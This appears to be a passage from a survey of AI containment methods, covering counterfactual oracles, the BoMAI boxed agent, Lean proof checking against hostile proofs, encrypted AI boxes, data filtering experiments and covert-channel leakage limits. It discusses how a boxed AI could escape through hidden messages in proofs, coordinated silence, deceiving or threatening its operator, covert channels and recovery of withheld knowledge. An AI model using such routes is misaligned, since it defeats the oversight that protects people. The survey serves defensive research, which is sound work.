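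The design has practical drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. Someone also has to find out the truth in the hidden cases. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment when its answer is hidden. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an answer is hidden, because the first oracle might predict this and adapt its answer to a world in which people read the second one's. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so its users still receive every real answer.

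The argument fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated judge or if training has given it some other goal. An oracle whose goal depends on events after its shutdown could put a persuasive message into an answer that people will read, and no limit on length would stop it. The counterfactual oracle is therefore closer to an alignment method than a containment method.

### An agent with no reason to leave the room

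*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a physical box with a similar limit on incentives. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), tries to maximise its reward only within the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

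No information leaves the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives no reward for the remaining steps. By the time its messages can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside would not increase them.

However, the agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could learn this wrongly. It might hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number the computer's memory finally holds. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that believes the second might try to trick the operator into starting something in the outside world that later changes the memory.

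Cohen and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to calculate what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial probability by a number β below 1. If β is ½, a hypothesis that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. Tracking the outside world during an episode should take more memory than tracking only the room, so the agent should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends.

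They proved that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1. A hypothesis is harmless in this sense if the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent caused during that episode. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The room works as intended, and nobody tampers with the computer.
- The agent considers the true description of the world possible from the start.
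- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not harmless needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate description of the world does.

The argument depends most on the assumption about memory. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared learning programs from a public leaderboard and found that, among those with above-median performance, programs for larger environments used more memory. This supports the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but it is far from showing that the assumption holds for every accurate hypothesis a general agent might form.

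The guarantee is also weak because it holds only eventually, with no date by which the agent becomes safe. Until then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect that, well before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in a shrinking share of episodes.

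No one could build the agent as described, because it would have to weigh an enormous range of possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still describes it as impractical and compares it to minimax, a method for perfect play in games such as chess. No computer can run minimax in full for chess, but practical chess programs were developed from it.

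Even an agent with no incentive to influence the outside world can affect it through the answer the operator takes away. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, so correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues do not consider deception dangerous in this setting, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again. They suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. That is reasonable for research that people can test slowly, but too optimistic for advice they act on at once, such as a convincing but faulty dam design that can kill people if it is built.

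The agent might also threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence requires the operator to recognise which of his later actions would help carry out the threat.

### Answers that people can check without trusting the author

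When a program can check the AI's answer, the AI's motives matter much less. Mathematical proofs are the best example. The AI writes a proof inside the box, a checker tests every step against the rules of logic, and only the checker's verdict leaves. The keepers learn that a theorem is true without reading anything the AI wrote.

Requiring a proof that a checker can verify is safer than accepting an ordinary yes-or-no answer. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of either a conjecture or its negation. If the rules of logic are consistent, at most one of the two has a proof, so the AI cannot choose between "true" and "false". It can only reveal the truth or stay silent. If it stays silent, its keepers cannot tell whether it failed to find a proof or withheld one.

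Most such checking now uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics that appeared in 2013. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof as code, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks the proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on.

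Lean's official guide includes a procedure for proofs from hostile authors. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for high-risk cases and gives "unaligned AI" as an example. It treats any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. The procedure has four steps:

1. The keepers write the statement of the theorem in a file of their own, without a proof.
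2. The AI submits a file containing the same statement with a proof.
3. A tool called comparator processes the AI's file in a sandbox and exports the proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, several independently written checkers test the proof. Comparator also confirms that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The keepers have to write the statement themselves because Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A version for all of Lean's natural numbers is false because they include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little damage, because no valid proof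 of the false statement exists. It would be worse if the keepers accidentally wrote an easy statement and then believed the AI had proved the hard one.

AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with checked code" could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

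Some statements are too long to check quickly. A system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Large proofs can also be hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. He had first put the code in a sandbox on his own computer because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

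The checker itself can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept any statement, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one of them. That bug did not affect the procedure with comparator, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the other one did. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how Ramana Kumar had published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

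One of the independent checkers lacked the second bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using several checkers therefore helps less against an intelligent adversary than against random errors. A verdict from Lean is still far better evidence than the opinion of a person who has read the AI's argument, and each repaired bug makes the next one harder to find. But Lean's guarantee depends on the software being correct, while the counting argument depends only on the number of possible outputs.

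#### Getting the proof itself out of the box

Mathematicians usually want the proof as well as the verdict. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warned that a valid proof can still contain a hidden message, because a theorem has many proofs and the AI chooses among them. He tried to remove this choice by asking yes-or-no questions, each to a newly created AI. He would first ask whether it could find a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until an AI found one. He would then ask the next AI whether it could find a proof of that length beginning with 0, and continue in this way for each digit.

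If every AI produces a proof whenever it can, the result is the shortest proof they can find, with ties broken by numerical order, so no AI chooses it. The basic method takes about two questions per digit, but Christiano estimated that a more efficient version would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

To make the AIs cooperate, Christiano would reward each one that found a proof and destroy each one that did not. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Commenters had pointed out that some AIs might accept destruction so that a later one could send a harmful message. By staying silent at the right moments, they could steer the search towards a proof containing that message. A "yes" would still be reliable, because the checker would have verified a proof, but each answer would again carry one bit chosen by the AIs.

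#### Questions without a checker

A checker needs an exact criterion of success. It can test whether two numbers multiply to a third, whether a schedule avoids clashes, or whether a program meets a written specification. No existing checker can determine whether a drug is safe for people, whether a tax reform will reduce poverty, or whether an AI's plan for its own release is wise. A laboratory can test the drug, but the tests will find only the kinds of harm they are designed to detect, and running them brings the AI's design into the outside world.

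Even an exact criterion covers only what people wrote into it. Christiano's example is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI. A checker that compares its predictions with observations would pass it. People could also require that the program do nothing else, but then they would have to define "nothing else" exactly.

### Running an AI under encryption

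A checker controls what the keepers read, but the AI's computer still gives off heat and radio waves while it works. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes making these emissions useless to the AI by running it under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

Suppose Anna wants a clerk to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds a secret 100 to each and hands over 103 and 105. The clerk returns 208, and Anna subtracts 200 to get 8. This trick works only for addition, and a clerk who learns one of the numbers can easily break it. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation. Craig Gentry discovered the first plausible scheme shortly before Christiano wrote. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes how a worker without the secret key can compute any result in encrypted form.

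Christiano's box works as follows:

1. The keepers encrypt the AI's program and all the data they want it to have.
2. A computer without the secret key runs the encrypted program. The AI's output is also encrypted.
3. The keepers destroy the AI, and a checking program, running under the same encryption, tests what it left behind.
4. The keepers decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the output passed.
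5. Only if it passed do they decrypt any more.

In Christiano's original version, the first AI outputs a second AI with a proof that the second is friendly, and the keepers decrypt only what the second AI produces.

Encryption hides everything about the program except its length. No feasible calculation would let someone who measured the computer's heat or radio waves detect any trace of the AI's reasoning. If one did, they could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length, which would break the encryption. Unlike a shield, which weakens the signals that leave a computer, encryption removes their connection to what the AI is thinking. This protection lasts only while the key stays secret. Decrypting the result can leak information about the key, so the keepers have to do it well away from the AI.

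The guarantee also assumes that the AI cannot break the encryption. Shovelain and Mckernon's logically omniscient AI could work out the secret key from the public one, so this box would not contain it. A limit of one bit on its output would still hold. Gentry's scheme relies on mathematical problems with no known fast solution, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

AI has begun to test such assumptions. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search in which its model found cryptographic weaknesses. In July, Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who saw a benefit in the timing because much of the world is now moving to encryption based on newer problems, and attacks by AI could show which of them deserve confidence. Current models' failure to break a cipher is weak evidence that a box relying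 on it would hold a more capable AI.

The greatest practical obstacle is slowness. *FHE can't save us*, a forum post on the proposal, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, so a task that normally takes a day would take between 2.7 and 2,700 years. The post also cites about 9 seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary ones. That is billions of times slower, well above the post's own range, so the slowdown must depend heavily on the operation and the method. According to the post, special chips and several breakthroughs could reduce the slowdown to 10 to 100 times.

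Encrypting only the finished model would take far less computation than encrypting its training as well. But the AI would then run unprotected throughout training, when it might already be capable enough to exploit a leak.

Whoever holds the secret key decides whether to release the AI, and *FHE can't save us* warns that this could concentrate a dangerous amount of power. It suggests splitting the key so that, for example, a minimum number of countries have to agree before anyone can use it. Sharing the computation among them as well would slow the computation by roughly another factor of 100. A commenter proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with shared computation, which he described as much faster and free of unproved mathematical assumptions. It would instead rely on the participants not pooling their shares.

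Whatever the method, the AI can still send information through the decrypted answer. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, the AI can choose only whether to provide it. If it has a thousand solutions, the AI can use its choice among them to send almost 10 bits. If the answer is a textbook, encryption gives its readers no protection. The encrypted box closes the covert channels and leaves only the intended one, which the keepers still need a checker for.

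One of the first people to reply to Christiano's post doubted that such a checker could exist for friendliness, arguing that proving the safety of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence would take much stronger methods than keeping one's own creation safe. Others replied that the checker would not have to judge an arbitrary program from scratch, because the AI would supply a proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The same distinction matters for the best-known impossibility theorem about containment.

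### Why no program can recognise every dangerous program

Alfonseca and colleagues based their claim that a superintelligence cannot be contained on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly when the first program's answer was that it would not, so that answer would be wrong.

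Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on given data will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then carries out some action that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it.
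4. Harm could therefore tell whether T stops, simply by judging HaltHarm.
5. Since no program can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and the harmful action might be opening a dam's floodgates. Judging whether this program is dangerous would then require settling the conjecture.

To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such an AI could run any program and had at least one way to harm people. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general, and that in practice people would have to accept some error rate, however small.

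#### Refusing whatever nobody has verified

The theorem is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines containment as stopping an AI from acting whenever it would do harm and allowing it to act in every other case. A box doesn't need to allow every harmless action. It can release only those outputs that come with a valid proof that they meet the keepers' criterion.

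Such a box makes mistakes, as the theorem requires, but all of them can be refusals of harmless outputs. In the floodgate example, it would refuse to run the program until somebody proved that no counterexample exists. Because of these mistakes, the keepers lose some useful answers, but they are not exposed to harm. The extreme case, a box that refuses everything, is easy to build.

The theorem also covers all possible programs, whereas keepers have to deal with particular ones. A program that prints "yes" or "no" and then stops is easy to analyse. A time limit also helps, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues even assume that isolation works, so that running T cannot harm anyone while it is cut off from the outside world. Their result is about predicting which programs are safe to let out, and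 it does not show that isolation or a one-bit limit must fail.

They considered formal verification, which means proving that a program has certain properties, but rejected it for superintelligence. They argued that it works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, while an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. This is a strong argument against verifying the AI itself, but a weaker one against verifying its output. The proof checker Lean, for example, checks a proof the same way whether a student or an AI that nobody understands wrote it.

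For most of the proposed uses, the difficulty is defining what to check. Keepers can often state a theorem in a few lines, but nobody has written a definition of harm to people that a program could check. A box that released only verified outputs could today release mathematical proofs and some software, but would have to withhold nearly all advice about medicine, politics or the climate.

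## Experiments on withholding knowledge from AI models

Limiting what an AI reads achieves little if it can infer what was withheld. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner could infer. In his story, humanity receives a signal from space at one bit per second, and its scientists study it.

After about five hours, the scientists notice that the signal roughly repeats itself from bit 16,385. They divide it into 32-bit groups and compare them. Unrelated groups would differ in about 16 bits, but the first group differs from the second in only 7 and from the 513th in only 6. Each group therefore resembles both its neighbour and the group 512 places later, much as a point in a picture resembles the points beside and below it, so the scientists suspect that the signal is an image before anyone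 has told them what it is.

Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal replied that those frames do not single out general relativity.

Data can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different observations. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For hypotheses A and B and data D,

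odds of A against B after seeing D = odds before × P(D|A) / P(D|B).

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the data don't change the odds between them, however clever the reasoner is. In a video with 30 frames per second, an apple falls about 2 centimetres between its release in the first frame and the third. At the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are smaller than one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by less than the width of an atom, and both predict the same pixels. The three frames may hold millions of bits, but practically none of them help decide between the theories.

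Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, which is easier to defend. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could list every theory short enough to write in a kilobyte, and general relativity would probably be among them. The list would also include an astronomical number of wrong theories, and Newton's would start out ranked higher because it takes fewer symbols to write down. A better defence uses the rest of the picture, where colours and shadows are evidence about light and matter. A reasoner who had worked out quantum theory and special relativity from such clues would find general relativity a natural way to add gravity. That would make the theory more plausible from the start, although the falling apple still would not test it.

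People containing a very capable AI cannot rely on scarce data to stop it from thinking of the right theory. Scarce data can only keep the AI from confirming the theory, and a single well-chosen observation may be enough to confirm it.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so researchers have tried to remove selected subjects from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text without the biology most relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

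Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% in a smaller final set. A milder version passes flagged documents to a small language model that separates hazardous papers from ordinary biology. Even the most compute-intensive version increased training compute by less than 1%.

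O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

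| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test of 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

In the version with separate answers, the filtered model did no better than guessing. When it could see the options, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because their wording still contained clues to the answer. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the original test, so it was not strong. They therefore showed that a filter can keep knowledge out of a weak model, which is easier than keeping it out of a strong one.

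#### Putting the knowledge back

The filtered models were hard to train on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of text, using 305 million tokens about that subject over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted learning it throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

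In absolute terms, this is still a small attack. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' earlier training data, and training on them took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to run short of good data before computing power, since the test and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to put together. A boxed AI would face the same shortage as long as its keepers control the information it receives.

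Filtering no longer protects a model once the prompt contains the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand them. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no model withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

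*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, lists online search as one way for a model trained on filtered data to gain the abilities its developers left out. If an AI can use a search engine, the training filter may do little more than make it look the information up first. Developers therefore also need to filter everything the AI reads after training.

#### Teaching falsehoods instead

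O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training text. This worked no better than leaving the subject out, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

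Models may also learn to discount some sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models learned more from sources that their other training data confirmed than from sources that it contradicted. People trying to contain an AI by misleading it would have to make their false text agree with everything else it reads, which is much harder than deleting a page.

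Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than habits. Models trained on text without toxic language have sometimes been easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering could more easily keep an AI from learning about a particular virus than stop it from lying.

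### Filtering in larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology. They tested both removing whole documents and hiding individual tokens. Hiding tokens can remove a remark on food poisoning from an article about indoor farming and keep the rest.

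The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, while their scores in subjects far from medicine did not noticeably fall. Restoring their medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to suppress that ability.

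These are the most encouraging results for anyone who wants to withhold knowledge from an AI, but a factor of 7,000 only delays learning. Suppose the factor stayed the same in a filtered model trained with a million times as much computing power as the largest one here. That model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 140 times the computing power of the largest one here. The factor might instead keep growing, as it did in the experiment, or shrink once a model is good enough to reconstruct medicine from biology. Models of 1.8 billion parameters are too small to show which would happen.

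Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models remained almost as good as unfiltered ones at telling medical text from other text. Developers can therefore train a filtered model to refuse medical questions. But the finding also suggests that a filtered AI could identify which subject its developers have withheld, even if it cannot work out the missing knowledge.

### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

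O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that companies which reported filtering their training data did not give details of how well it had worked. The Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

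| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, trained without it | 81.0% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had added 57.2 points over the predecessor, and the released model kept 47.7 of them, so the removal erased about a sixth of the improvement.

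*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept ordinary programming. But finding weak points in code takes mostly the same understanding as repairing it, and the ordinary programming evidently taught the model most of what it needed to hack.

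The comparison is also a poor test of withholding knowledge, because the new model builds on Kimi K3. Moonshot removed material from the later stages of training, after K3 had already been trained on its own data. The new model kept whatever K3 had learned about computer security, and could use it through better general reasoning. Moonshot's figures show that a developer cannot remove much of a skill by cutting material late in training. A model never trained on security material might have done considerably worse.

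An independent test supports the same conclusion. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. No earlier model with downloadable parameters had reached that level.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that K3's weakness at hacking might have been an accidental result of gaps in its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced questions about cyberattacks, so text on that subject would have been rare in K3's training data. This explanation is speculative, but if it is correct, the gap lasted for one version of the model.

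Dangerous knowledge is easier to deduce from harmless knowledge in hacking than in biology. Any sufficiently good reader can find a flaw in a program by studying its code, but nobody can deduce from general principles which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory experiment. A filter can withhold such observations, but it cannot stop a model from drawing conclusions from the material it leaves in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved.

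### Recovering withheld facts from scattered hints

Deleting every statement of a fact can leave plenty of evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can combine such evidence. They invented code names for five large cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the coded city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

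No single statement identifies the city. A distance from Sydney narrows its location to a circle on the globe, and it usually takes three such circles to fix a point. Together, the statements contain far more information than is needed to identify the city. Picking one city out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and a distance rounded to the nearest 100 kilometres can supply up to 7.6 bits because it has about 200 possible values.

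The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. They had not trained it on any questions of this kind and did not let it reason step by step, but it still answered correctly far more often than a baseline that used shuffled questions. In other tests, models trained only on single coin tosses could state how biased the coin was, and models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could write its definition.

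The results were unreliable. The model never learned some of the functions, and its distance estimates became worse for cities closer than those in the training data. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both. When they put up to 200 hints in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did worse. Current models can reason at length before they answer, so we can probably infer little about them from this comparison.

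The task in the experiment was also easier than inferring a real secret. The model received thousands of hints in a uniform format, all about five places it already knew well, so it only had to recognise Paris rather than discover something new. Hints about dangerous biology would be scattered among unrelated documents, and a filter would remove many of them along with the explicit statements.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* studied a different kind of inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training data to explain examples it meets later. A developer who checks each batch of training data separately could miss this, because neither the facts nor the examples are revealing on their own. Removing the connection would require knowing in advance which harmless texts are related. Treutlein and colleagues mention that descriptions of standard laboratory procedures could contain hints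 about hazardous biology, but an AI that has never read such descriptions would be of little use to a laboratory.

Greater scale and capability thus seem to have opposing effects on withholding knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, but in those of Treutlein and colleagues, the stronger model was better at working out missing information. Neither group measured both effects in the same models, and all the models they tested are far weaker than those of late 2026, so extending either trend to a superintelligence would be guesswork.

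The data-processing inequality fully protects a withheld fact only if the remaining text contains no information about it. Experiments can show that a fact is recoverable when a model recovers it, but they cannot show that the text contains no information about the fact, because a better model may recover what every tested model missed.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers use historical text to test whether a model can infer real discoveries. They train the model only on writing from before a certain date, then ask it about something discovered later. They already know the correct answer, which the model should never have read.

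One natural test is whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Unlike three frames of an apple, that text includes evidence on which Einstein's theory and Newton's disagree. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and they later put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century. The model would have this crucial observation and much of the mathematics, so the test would mainly measure its reasoning.

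A group at the University of Zurich has trained a family of such models, called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Each has 4 billion parameters, about 1/700 as many as Kimi K3, and there is much less old text than modern text to train on. If such a model fails to arrive at relativity, the most likely reason is that it is too weak.

A success would raise the opposite suspicion, that the model had seen the answer. Digital copies of old books often include a modern preface or an editor's footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. If one token in 10,000 in a collection of 100 billion comes from after the cutoff, the model has trained on 10 million tokens of later text, as much as several dozen novels. A model can learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English training documents that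 occasionally quoted a French phrase.

Contamination can also enter after the main training. To make such a model answer questions, researchers usually show it example conversations, which a modern person or AI has to write. The questions later put to the model may also give away part of the discovery. Asking whether gravity could be a curvature of space supplies the central idea, and even a neutral question about Mercury's orbit reveals which of thousands of puzzles in the old literature is worth attention. Choosing one puzzle out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information.

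A fair test would let the model choose its own problem, and would compare its answers with those of a second model trained on the same books after a stricter search for text written after the cutoff date. If the model proposed something close to Einstein's theory under these conditions, that would show that removing a discovery from an AI's training data does not prevent the AI from making it. Repeated failure would be much less informative. Einstein worked from what was known before 1915, so a model that fails with the same material is limited by its own ability rather than by the information.

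## Measured leakage from computers cut off from networks

If an AI can work out what its keepers withheld, containment depends more on what the AI can send out. Computer security researchers have studied how to stop programs from leaking data for over fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run an untrusted program without letting it leak the customer's data. A company might use an outside program to calculate its payroll and worry that the program will report the salaries to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a customer can complain about wrong results but usually sees no sign of a leak.

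Some leaks use ordinary files and messages, which an operating system can block. Others use effects that nobody meant to carry messages. For example, the program's owner has to see the bill for its services, and the amount can encode a few bits or tens of bits. A program also affects the speed of the computer it shares with others. That effect may be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can send a message reliably through any effect greater than zero.

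Lampson's general remedy was masking, in which the customer decides in advance everything the program puts into such channels, including its price and its running time. The operating system then enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson warned that this could be inefficient, and suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage should limit the rate of leakage instead. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

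### Thresholds in bits per second

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for secure computers, classed leakage through a covert channel as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most uses. It recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds.

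These figures were compromises between security and speed. Gligor (1993) found their justification unsatisfactory and argued that the right limit depends on the secret being protected. He made the argument in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes. For a key that stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggested a limit of about 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before all of it has leaked.

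At the other extreme, Gligor described a collection of 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. He considered that threat negligible, partly because an attacker would need to use the channel for so long that someone would probably notice.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety. In their example, the first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is

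n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as the message grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, but it delivers 4 bits without error in 15 units of time. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in the first unit and nothing but noise afterwards. It also has zero capacity, yet it could reveal all but 28 bits of a 128-bit key, and a computer can quickly try the 268 million remaining possibilities.

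Channel capacity is defined for very long messages, so it may not show whether a short secret such as a password can leak. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" that specifies how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. For example, such a rule might allow at most 10 bits a week, with 90% of them correct.

### Measurements on air-gapped computers

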